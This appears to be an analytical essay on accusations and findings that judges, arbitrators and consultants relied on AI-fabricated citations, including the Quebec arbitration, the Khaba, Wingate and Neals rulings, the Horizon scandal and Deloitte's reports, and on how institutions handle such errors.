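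Sheehan did not ban AI from arbitration. He accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translation aids if they remain responsible for the reasons. He also said that courts should not set aside every award with a false reference. A court should consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the result. An award might therefore stand if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor issue, but in this case the false sources were central to the reasoning.

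The health authority had relied on two Canadian immigration cases in which the losing side blamed software called Chinook. Both challenges failed because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. The immigration department described Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays files, uses no AI and cannot make decisions. Sheehan found that these cases didn't help the authority because the evidence before him supported the opposite conclusion.

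Losing parties made the same complaint about human assistants long before chatbots. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitration award in South Africa in 1999 as a trainee lawyer. The arbitrator had told Milo his view of the dispute and later revised the draft heavily. The losing company learned about the draft from the arbitrator's itemized bill and accused the arbitrator of delegating the decision. The country's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include a first draft. The parties' agreement and the arbitrator's supervision both mattered, and both are missing when an arbitrator uses an AI tool without telling the parties or checking its output.

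### The appeal over Acting Judge Khaba's judgment

In South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. Acting Judge Themba Khaba of the Johannesburg High Court ordered that they stay. The errors were in a second judgment, which Khaba gave when the father tried to appeal and which kept the children at the school in the meantime.

Khaba had cited a case called "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA" for the point that emotional and developmental harm to children is irreparable. The father's lawyers became suspicious because they didn't see why a car manufacturer would be involved in such a case. They found only a tax dispute involving Volkswagen, according to Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026). The father also ran the judgment through AI-detection software, which reported a "high risk in terms of citation integrity".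 This result was a reason to check the citations, but it didn't show who had written the judgment.

The errors in *FJL v TGO* (2026) were checked unusually thoroughly. Judge Ingrid Opperman of the Gauteng High Court records that a court researcher and a senior law librarian both confirmed them, and that the mother's lawyers agreed with the list. Most involved real cases with wrong references or altered quotations. For example, Khaba attributed a sentence from a November 2025 judgment to a 2012 judgment. Careless copying could explain that mistake, but it doesn't easily explain why he cited *Lubbe*, a case that does not exist, in five paragraphs.

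Both sides also accepted that the mother's junior lawyer had not supplied the false references, although Khaba had attributed some of them to her in the judgment. That ruled out the most likely innocent explanation, that a lawyer had supplied them, as happened with the Georgia orders, which lawyers had drafted.

The father still lost his appeal on July 31, 2026, when all three judges upheld the order. Two of them said it was correct and declined to discuss AI. His own lawyer had accepted that the errors did not make Khaba's order void. Opperman wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*, but she made no finding because Khaba had not had a chance to respond. She then applied the real law to the facts and reached the same result. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father had been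 denied his constitutional right to a hearing.

Opperman referred Khaba to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. The body that disciplines permanent judges has no clear authority over acting ones, according to *Acting judge told to explain possible AI 'hallucinations' in judgment* (Broughton, 2026). The father showed that something had gone badly wrong and may have exposed professional misconduct, but he did not change where his children go to school.

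### Why only one challenge succeeded

| Dispute | Best evidence | What the errors affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenspan v. Musk* | A real case cited for the opposite of what it held | A second reason for accepting a late motion | Judge deleted the passage, kept the ruling and blamed human error |
| *LaPaglia v. Valve* | Uncited facts from outside the record | Findings about competition | Dismissed because too little money was at stake |
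| *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* | Five non-existent sources | All the authority for the arbitrator's analysis | Award annulled |
| Khaba appeal | A non-existent case and many wrong references | Several points, including harm to the children | Order upheld, acting judge referred to regulator |

Proof that a cited source did not exist clearly helped. The parties in Quebec and Johannesburg could show this by looking up the references, and in Johannesburg the other side agreed. Greenspan and LaPaglia instead had to persuade a judge that AI had made the kinds of errors people also make.

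The different outcomes owe more to what the reviewing courts could do than to how important the errors were. *Lubbe* mattered too, since the mother had to prove irreparable harm to get the order. But the South African judges could look at the facts, apply genuine law and decide whether the order was right. Sheehan also saw nothing in Jeanniot's conclusion that required him to annul it, but he had no power to decide whether it was right or to supply proper reasons on the arbitrator's behalf. He could only leave the award standing on fictitious sources or send the parties to someone else. He noted that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might keep a decision despite a similar breach.

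This gives the loser of an arbitration a particular reason to blame AI. If Jeanniot had badly misread four real cases, Osman would probably have been unable to get the award annulled, because legal error is not a ground for annulment. Because the cases were invented, the error counted as a breach of procedure. Other losing parties will notice, and some will try to present ordinary legal mistakes as signs of AI. Sheehan's requirement that the breach be serious and matter to the result offers some protection against that.

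India's Supreme Court set a much stricter rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, decided on July 2, 2026. It held that courts must set aside any decision that relies on "an iota" of fake AI-generated material, whether or not the material affected the result. Under that rule, the order about the children's school would have been set aside, and the family would have had to argue the case again.

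The Indian rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. It also saves courts from guessing what a judge would have decided without the fake case, which can be difficult. But the winning party suffers for the judge's carelessness, and a party that deserved to lose can escape the result by finding one fake citation. If an appeal court can decide the question properly, the South African approach seems better. The Indian rule makes more sense where nobody can correct the reasoning, although even there it goes too far when the fake citation concerns a side issue.

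Before the Khaba appeal, the consequences for judges had looked more uniform. The Star reported in late 2025 that Charlotin's database included six judges, and that none of their faulty rulings had survived. Such counts need care because they could easily include rulings that failed for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2026, Broughton, in *South Africa* (2026), reported that South Africa's Labour Court had criticized an employment commissioner, Menzi Fakude, for relying on a non-existent judgment, apparently without checking AI output. The court treated his ruling as void because the employer's insolvency protection barred the proceedings, so the ruling would have failed even if its citations had been correct.

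### Can an outsider check a judge's denial?

Quinn's explanation may well be true, but nobody outside his chambers can easily confirm it. He was ruling on an accusation about his own work, and the court holds any records that could be used to check his answer.

Judges also have a motive to blame mistakes on people rather than AI. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who helped write guidelines on judges' use of AI, told the San Francisco Chronicle that an AI error by a judge would be worse now because of all the publicity. Denials are also sometimes incomplete. The federal judge Henry Wingate attributed the mistakes in one of his orders to clerical error before he acknowledged that a member of his staff had used AI. These are reasons to examine Quinn's explanation carefully, but they are not evidence that it is false.

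Readers can check parts of a denial. If a judge says a wrong reference was a typing error, there should be a real case with a similar name or number that supports the point. If he says he misread a decision, the decision should contain the words that misled him, as *Jones* does. A judge could make checking easier by explaining where each error came from, since readers can't check a general statement that all the errors were human.

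Opperman refused to ask Khaba for a private explanation because the parties could not have examined it. A formal inquiry avoids that problem but is slow. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary on the Quebec case, suggests that fake citations in the text of a decision might justify an exception to the secrecy of deliberations, so that a court could order the decision-maker to explain how they used AI and hand over the prompts. Jeanniot's story could then have been checked, because his prompts would show whether he had asked the tool for extra authorities or for an answer.

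The suggestion would allow the intrusion only when there is evidence that anyone can verify, so the landlord couldn't demand the small-claims judge's chat logs merely because AI makes things up. It would help someone in Greenspan's position less, because a case misread by AI looks much like one misread by a person. Such disputes may become more common. Patrice recalls a developer of legal AI tools predicting that invented cases would soon disappear but misinterpretations of real ones would remain. A party who finds such a misreading can still appeal against it without proving where it came from.

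## What happens when the AI errors are real and the institution is slow to admit them?

In July 2025 two American federal judges each withdrew a faulty ruling within a day of receiving a complaint. Neither officially acknowledged that AI was involved until October, after a senator asked. In Britain, the Post Office insisted for most of two decades that its accounting software was reliable, and courts convicted hundreds of people whose accounts the software had got wrong or may have got wrong. In each case the institution, unlike the people complaining, had the records that would have shown what went wrong.

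### Judge Wingate's order of July 20, 2025

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and the teaching of listed "divisive concepts" in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organizations sued in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, arguing that the law was vague and violated their freedom of speech. On July 20 Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

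The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued in the roles it gave them, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Some of the 11, such as the Mississippi Library Association, were real organizations. The order also claimed without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programs. It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn declarations by four people who do not appear in the record.

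The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on July 22, and the plaintiffs did not object to a correction. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a new version, which the court stamped July 20, and took the original off the public docket. Five days later, Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* that the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 appeal decision that they could not find. An appeals court later confirmed that the case does not exist.

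The state asked Wingate to explain the errors and restore the original to the docket. It expected an appeal and argued that the appeal judges would need a complete record, according to News From The States. He refused on August 1. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* quotes him as writing, "No further explanation is warranted." He called the errors clerical and relied on Rule 60(a) of the federal civil rules, which lets a court correct clerical mistakes and oversights. Courts normally use that rule when an order fails to record what the judge meant, such as when a clerk types the wrong sum. It is hard to apply to four witnesses who may not exist.

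The lawyers had no way to make Wingate explain his errors, the way a judge can make a lawyer explain a fake citation. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that nobody would learn what had happened unless an appeals court demanded an explanation. Before any appeals court did, Grassley (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Wingate a letter on October 6 listing the errors and asking about AI.

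Wingate (2025) replied on October 21 through the federal courts' administrative office. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that composes its own answers, to compile public information from the docket, and that the draft had gone onto the docket without his chambers' usual review. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to check facts, not a flaw in the legal reasoning or the result. He said he had removed the original because he feared people might cite it, especially those without lawyers.

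The docket did record that one order had replaced another, and the clerk's office kept a copy of the original. But marking the original as superseded, as the state had asked, would have warned people not to cite it while keeping it visible.

Wingate's explanation that a draft was posted instead of the final opinion is also incomplete. If a properly reviewed final opinion existed, he should have been able to post it on July 23, yet the version he posted still cited *Cousins*. Either nobody had checked its citations, or whoever did failed to notice that the case does not exist. His letter did not mention *Cousins*, although Vance and Bose had questioned it in print almost three months earlier.

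### What the Fifth Circuit decided

In August 2025, after a hearing, Wingate had issued a preliminary injunction to block parts of the law until a trial. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi's Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked* reports that the injunction left in force, for example, the part that forbids schools to give preferential treatment by race or sex. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. On October 22, 2026, the court vacated the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over the case.

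Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job", but the complaints it combines have different consequences. The fabricated material was in the July order, while the appeal was about the August injunction, and an invented plaintiff in July doesn't by itself make the August ruling wrong. The fabrications are a much better reason for changing the judge. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, notes that the panel applied both of the circuit's tests for reassignment and found both met. Under one test, the court considers whether the judge could set aside earlier views and whether a change would protect the appearance of justice, and weighs these against the work that would have to be repeated. Under the other, it asks whether a reasonable observer would question the judge's impartiality. Neither test requires the appeals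 court to find that the judge reached the wrong result.

The majority also said that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Such an error can justify vacating an injunction whether or not anyone used AI. Smith mixed this complaint with the one about AI when he wrote that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had ignored and manipulated the law. Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the July draft, and judges also misread precedents without AI, so Smith's remark challenges the authorship of the legal reasoning with very little evidence.

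The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read it. According to The Free Speech Center's *Miss. DEI ban can go into full effect after 5th Circuit reversal* (2026), the panel said that the law does not cover scholarly or student activities, and that the plaintiffs were wrong to think it would ban discussion of civil rights or *Of Mice and Men*. The new judge will therefore consider a narrower law than the one the plaintiffs described. Two of the three judges supported this reading. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph, which contained the result.

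The blocked provisions would not take effect until the plaintiffs' deadline to request a rehearing had passed or the court had denied one. The panel did not sanction Wingate.

### What the errors showed about the merits

At the oral argument in August 2026, Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether the use of false AI material was a serious matter. McDuff agreed that it was but added, "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order, according to Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a judge on the panel asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. McDuff's point and the judge's concern could both be valid, since a judge may make a decision himself and still base it partly on something false.

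A party that wants a restraining order must show, among other things, that it will probably win the case and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The invented material could have affected both.

| Invented material | What it could have affected |
|---|---|
| 11 extra plaintiffs | How many people the law seemed to harm, and whom the order protected |
| Two extra defendants | Who had to obey the order |
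| Cancelled programs at three institutions | Whether the harm had already begun |
| Four phrases attributed to the law | Whether the law was vague or restricted speech |
| Four declarations | Whether there was evidence for the facts |
| *Cousins* | Whether earlier decisions supported the plaintiffs |

The false quotations from the law are the most serious errors. The plaintiffs were challenging the law's wording, and a judge who believes that it bans "critical race theory" by name is assessing wording it doesn't contain. That mistake is hard to fit within Wingate's later definition of "clerical", which excluded errors in core legal reasoning.

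None of this shows that the plaintiffs should have lost. Without the inventions, the case still had real plaintiffs, a real law and an argument that teachers couldn't tell what the law prohibited. Even after the Fifth Circuit's explanation, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the Associated Press that it was still "murky" what teachers could discuss. A clerk's use of Perplexity is almost no help in judging whether the law is constitutional, which requires reading the law and the precedents.

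Most of the inventions helped the plaintiffs by adding victims, harm and more objectionable wording. That would fit McDuff's account, which implies that someone had already chosen the result and asked the tool to write in support of it. But the tool might also have picked up the plaintiffs' side from their complaint and presented it to an undecided clerk. The prompts and early drafts would help distinguish these possibilities, but Wingate released neither with his letter.

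### Judge Neals and the CorMedix opinion

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, quoted words that did not appear in them and attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made. The company's lawyers found the errors by comparing the opinion with its sources and wrote to him about them on July 22. By then, plaintiffs in another New Jersey securities case had already cited the opinion to their own judge. Neals withdrew it on July 23 with a short notice that the court had entered it in error.

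The first explanation was a leak to a reporter that a "temporary assistant" had used AI. The Washington Times (2025) attributes the leak to the judge's office. In October, Neals confirmed to Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research and that his chambers had issued the draft before anyone reviewed it or checked its citations. He said the intern had broken the rules of his chambers and of the law school. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that his chambers' ban on AI in research and drafting had been verbal before the incident, and that he then put it in writing.

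Neals handled the ruling itself better than Wingate did. He withdrew the whole opinion and said a new one would follow, which left room for the reasoning to change. Wingate corrected the text in a day and kept the result. Neither judge told the parties in July how the errors had happened, although a few sentences would have been enough.

Using a Senate committee to get those sentences is risky, because a senator could easily send such letters only to judges whose rulings he dislikes, and Wingate's ruling had blocked a law that many Republicans support. There is good reason to doubt that Grassley did this. He wrote to Wingate, a Reagan appointee, and also to a Biden appointee about an unrelated shareholder lawsuit. He asked about errors that the parties had already documented, and those questions deserved an answer whatever his views on DEI.

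### How a hidden error helps later false accusations

An institution's denial is useful evidence only if the institution would have said something different had the accusation been true. Suppose that a ruling contains a false quotation, and that readers put the chance that AI produced it at *p*. The judge denies it. Assume that judges always deny AI use when the mistake was human, and that when AI was responsible they deny it with probability *q*. After the denial, the chance that AI was responsible is

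$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a judge used AI, and the judge denies it. If only one in ten judges who used AI would hide it, the denial lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If eight in ten would hide it, the chance falls only to 44 percent, so even an honest denial does little to persuade anyone. (The one-in-ten and eight-in-ten figures are invented.) Each time a concealment comes to light, people raise their estimate of how many judges would hide AI use, and honest judges' denials become less convincing.

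Judge Quinn, who blamed scrivener's errors for the mistakes in his ruling on Elon Musk's motion, may have used AI without admitting it. A few months earlier, errors that Judge Wingate had called "clerical" had turned out to come from Perplexity, so readers who remembered that case had some reason to doubt Quinn. Two cases can't establish how often judges conceal AI use, because a judge who admits it at once attracts less attention than Wingate did, and nobody can count those who have never admitted it.

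Removing the faulty document does further damage. The public could compare Wingate's two versions only because the state had attached the original to a later motion, and Smith wrote that the panel was "lucky" to have it. If courts replace orders and hide the originals, a losing party can claim that the judge secretly changed the ruling, and an innocent court will have trouble disproving it. Readers also can't tell whether a short list of known errors means that the court makes few mistakes or that it removes them well.

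The suspicion had already spread to a case where nobody had shown an AI error. In February 2026, another Fifth Circuit panel decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a Texas election law case. Judge Edith Jones noted that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which she conceded it was "uncertain" whether he had meant this case. She still quoted Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Jones's opinion and later joined Smith's.

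The trial judge in the Texas case volunteered that he had used AI, and an appeals court cited his AI use as a warning. Wingate at first refused to explain, and his case went to another judge. If judges who disclose AI use are also criticized, others may conclude that it is safest to keep quiet. Appeals courts could change that by treating disclosed, checked AI use as unremarkable and reserving criticism for fabrications and concealment.

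### The Horizon scandal

The British Post Office made the opposite mistake to the landlord's by trusting a computer system over the people who used it. Most British post offices are small businesses whose managers, called subpostmasters, were responsible under their contracts for missing money. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon began to show shortfalls that many of them could not explain.

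Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000, which doubled when she followed the instructions. Many others could say only that the figures were wrong and that they had not taken the money. Subpostmasters later testified that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them, which it could do because English law allows private prosecutions. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, although an internal investigator had found no evidence that she had stolen anything. In some cases the Post Office accepted a plea only if the defendant did not blame Horizon, which kept the complaint out of court.

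In 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law. These laws probably cleared some guilty people too, because nobody re-examined the cases one by one. The government accepted this so that innocent people would not have to wait years for an appeal.

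### How the label "pretext" protects errors

Some subpostmasters did steal, and a thief with missing money to explain might well blame the computer. An innocent person with a faulty computer would say the same thing, so only an examination of the software could tell them apart. It was not absurd for the Post Office to suspect that a complaint was a guilty person's excuse, but it was a mistake to decide that the complaint did not justify an examination.

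In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. Her lawyers had attacked Horizon's reliability and asked for more of its records, and a Fujitsu engineer had testified in support of the system. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Her conviction became a reason to disbelieve the next person who complained. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, but Misra's side did not see that advice until 2020.

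This is a serious problem for any rule that institutions should ignore vague complaints. "AI makes things up" and "the computer must be wrong" are about equally vague, but the landlord can look up the cases in the ruling, while Misra could not inspect Horizon. Her conviction strongly supports Dashti's proposal for a lower threshold where the other side holds the records. Many similar complaints are also a warning, even if none of the people making them can prove anything alone.

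Mississippi's lawyers had an ulterior motive, since they wanted to save a law their state had passed. But dismissing their motion as political would have left four invented witnesses in a federal court order.

### The presumption that computers work properly

A change in English law made it easier for the Post Office to win its prosecutions. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement in 1997. It thought prosecutors would struggle to meet it for complex systems, and most computer errors were either obvious or the result of wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

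Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. This is sensible for a speedometer or a clock, because faults tend to show up and another device can check the reading. But a large program can work correctly millions of times and fail only when, say, a connection drops in the middle of a transaction. Evidence of such failures was in error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled.

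Keeping section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction. Prosecutors could satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, and a witness who would defend Horizon in court would probably have signed one. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a better rule to the government in 2020. A party relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known bugs, security checks and record of changes. If those documents raised doubts, or the party could not produce them, it would have to prove the record was reliable.

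From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It wanted to separate complex software from everyday items such as text messages and breathalysers, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone works. The presumption was still law at the end of 2025.

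## How does suspicion of AI affect audits and commissioned reports?

In September 2026 Andrew Little, the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, said without offering evidence that AI had written "large chunks" of a consultants' report on his city council's staffing. The claim was easy to believe because the council had already found serious counting errors in the report, and the same firm's reports for other governments had contained invented sources. An accusation like this can damage a consultants' report more than it would damage a court ruling, because the report isn't binding.

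### Wellington's staffing report

In August 2025 the council's new chief executive, Matt Prosser, hired the consulting firm Deloitte to look for savings. The report, *Future Fit Pōneke*, cost NZ$435,000 and came out that November. Deloitte compared the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households with what it thought the council needed, and concluded that the council had 330 too many employees, according to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025). Cutting them would reduce the workforce by 18.5 percent and save $33.9 million. Deloitte also found that the council managed only 20 percent of its contracts through its central system.

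Prosser called the report a "diagnostic snapshot" that the council would now test (Inside Government, *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report*, 2025). The council workers' union, the Public Service Association, wanted him to reject it. The union said the comparison ignored services that many other councils don't provide, such as social housing, and the extra 22,000 people who commute into the city each day. It also pointed to fine print warning readers to validate the report's assumptions and not to rely on them for decisions. Its only complaint about AI was about Deloitte's proposal to use more of it in place of experienced staff.

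The counting errors came to light later. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that Deloitte had counted some current employees a second time as vacant roles. It had also treated any role with "project" in the title as a duplicate and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower public spending. It had counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million. A paper for a council meeting in late August 2026 called the assumptions behind the figure of 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, before allowing for other possible mistakes.

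### How much the counting errors matter

Deloitte's estimate was a subtraction. If the council has *S* full-time employees and serves *H* households, and a suitable council would have *b* employees per 1,000 households, the excess is

$$E = S - \frac{bH}{1000}$$

Since 330 people were 18.5 percent of the workforce, Deloitte must have started from about 1,784 employees and thought that about 1,454 were enough. If the whole correction from 330 to 284 came from the staff count, Deloitte had overcounted by 46 people. That is less than 3 percent of the workforce, but it inflated the excess by 16 percent because the excess is much smaller than the workforce.

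The saving is doubtful too. Deloitte's figures work out to about $103,000 per position. At that rate, cutting 284 positions would save about $29 million instead of $33.9 million. The rate may also be too high if Deloitte calculated it from the same inflated salaries.

The union's original objection could matter more than any of this, because it concerns *b*. If social housing and commuters mean that Wellington needs 5 percent more staff per household than Deloitte assumed, the excess drops from 284 to about 211. If Wellington needs 20 percent more, there is no excess. To settle which figure is right, somebody would have to work out how many staff those services need, which a recount of existing staff can't show.

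All these problems would be just as serious if a person had written the whole report. The council could have found the double counting without asking who wrote the report, by comparing Deloitte's figures with its own payroll.

### What the mayor's claim adds

Little made his claim in a radio interview on September 1. He didn't say which sections AI had written or how he knew. When Wong asked for comment, the mayor's office referred him to the council paper on the errors. That paper is good evidence that the report is inaccurate, but the errors are a poor guide to whether AI wrote it. Analysts were counting people twice long before they had AI. The "project" rule looks like a crude keyword search, which a hurried consultant could have set up as easily as a chatbot. None of the errors that Wong lists is an invented source, which would be a much stronger sign of AI.

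Little may have had better evidence that he didn't mention. As mayor, he could have heard something from council staff or from Deloitte. But listeners could not check the claim, and Deloitte had not settled the matter. A week earlier, its spokesperson had said that the firm uses "AI-enabled tools where appropriate" and that a human must sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions. That describes Deloitte's general practice and would be true whether AI had written most of this report or none of it. The firm also said it was satisfied with the report's conclusions, although the council had just shown that the main conclusion rested on a miscount.

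The mayor's claim about AI doesn't explain why he accepted only part of the report either. He found its criticism of contract management useful and called the council's systems a "disaster", but dismissed the rest as a waste of time. If AI wrote large chunks of the report, it may also have written the part he found useful. The counting errors, unlike the claim about AI, give him a reason to reject the staffing figure and keep the finding about contracts.

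Proof that AI wrote much of the report would leave the estimate of 284 unchanged, but it would give the council good reason to check that every source in the report exists and to ask what it had paid $435,000 for. Depending on the contract, the council might also be able to ask for some of its money back.

On September 7 the council announced a net cut of 47 jobs. The Public Service Association opposed the cut in *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), complaining that the council had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on "an AI-penned report" based on incorrect and outdated information. The union stated as fact that AI had written the report, without attributing the claim to the mayor, who had made it without evidence six days earlier. The complaint about incorrect and outdated information was well supported and would have been enough. By combining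 the two, the union gave Deloitte the chance to answer the weaker charge, much as Aaron Greenspan did for the defendants when he accused a judge of using AI.

### Three earlier reports with invented sources

People had good reason to find Little's claim plausible. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a A$440,000 Deloitte report on the computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some of its sources did not exist and alerted the media. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes three non-existent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. On the Friday before a long weekend, the department posted a corrected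 version online with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed.

BusinessNow.mt reports that only the corrected version disclosed Deloitte's use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee but insisted that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

The next case came from Canada, where Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte more than a million dollars for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. These are harder to notice than citations with invented authors, because a reader who looks up the researcher will find a real person in the right field. Deloitte's Canadian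 firm said it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the report, and it stood by the recommendations.

In Western Australia, Deloitte disclosed its use of AI from the start. The state had paid A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth, and the report stated that Deloitte had used generative AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread. The references still included sources that did not exist. *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that someone pointed this out on Reddit in October 2026 and that Deloitte called the mistakes minor. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix. Two costs for one possible merger added up to A$659 million, but the report gave the total as A$399 million.

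The state government asked for a quick refund and told Deloitte to correct and reissue the report. It said it had been told the errors did not change the modelling or findings. In late November it suspended Deloitte from state government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

| Report | What was wrong | Did Deloitte admit using AI? | Conclusions |
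|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | Invented academic sources and a court quotation | Yes, in the corrected version | Kept |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Invented studies under real researchers' names | Yes, for some citations | Kept |
| Western Australia | Invented sources and wrong cost totals | Yes, in the original report | Kept |
| Wellington | Miscounted staff and overstated costs | Only that it uses AI in its work generally | Deloitte kept 330, the council suggests 284 |

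Stanciuc mentions similar problems with AI-written reports at Deloitte's rivals KPMG and PwC in 2026. KPMG withdrew its report, which was about AI. A firm can withdraw its own publication fairly easily, but a government that has commissioned advice on hospitals or universities still has to decide whether to follow it.

These cases make it more likely that Deloitte used AI in Wellington, but they don't show how much more likely. Deloitte is a network of national firms that together produce a huge number of reports, and nobody has counted how many contain invented sources. One important difference from Wellington is that critics in all three cases could name sources that did not exist. Little's critics could reasonably ask him to name such sources too.

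### When does a false reference undermine a conclusion?

Deloitte said or implied in each case that the false references did not affect its findings, which can be true. A reference is *decorative* if removing it would change neither the report's conclusion nor the level of confidence in it. An example is a citation for the uncontroversial statement that nurses are in short supply. A reference is *supporting* if the conclusion would survive without it but with weaker evidence, and *essential* if the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

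A reader can usually tell which it is by working backwards from the conclusion:

1. Write down the conclusion, including any number in it.
2. Find every statement that relies on the false source, and cross out those that have no other support.
3. Check whether the conclusion still follows from what remains, and how confident a reader should now be.

The third step is easier to see in odds. Suppose a government has no idea whether paying nurses a bonus keeps them in rural hospitals, so it starts at even odds. Three independent studies each triple the odds that the bonus works, raising them to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. If one study turns out to be invented, the odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and the government might reasonably pay the bonus anyway. If the report had cited only the invented study, the government would be back at 50 percent. An invented study is no evidence either way,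 so discovering that it was invented would not show that the bonus fails.

A false source may matter to one of a report's conclusions but not to another. Much of Deloitte's criticism of the Australian welfare system concerned the system itself, including how hard it was to trace its rules back to the legislation. An investigator establishes that by comparing the rules with the law, so an invented academic paper has little bearing on it. The false court quotation matters more to the report's account of what the law requires, though Deloitte could in principle have replaced it with a real authority for the same point.

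In Newfoundland, some of the invented studies were cited to support claims about whether measures to recruit and keep health workers were worth their cost. Few readers could judge that from general knowledge. If a claim had no other support, the recommendation based on it should have gone back for review, beyond correcting the footnote.

### Can a firm repair the reference afterwards?

A firm that finds a false reference will naturally look for a real one to support the same sentence. The new reference may support the conclusion, but the firm may overlook evidence against it. The Quebec arbitrator took the same risk when he asked an AI tool for authorities after reaching his decision.

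Rudge noticed that the corrected Australian report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more new ones. He reasonably inferred that the original claim had not been based on any particular source, though the claim could still be true. He did not want people to reject the whole report, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence about the welfare system. A better correction would be for the firm to search for all the good evidence on a question, such as rural bonuses, instead of looking for sources to support an existing sentence. It would then report what it found, even if the recommendation had to change.

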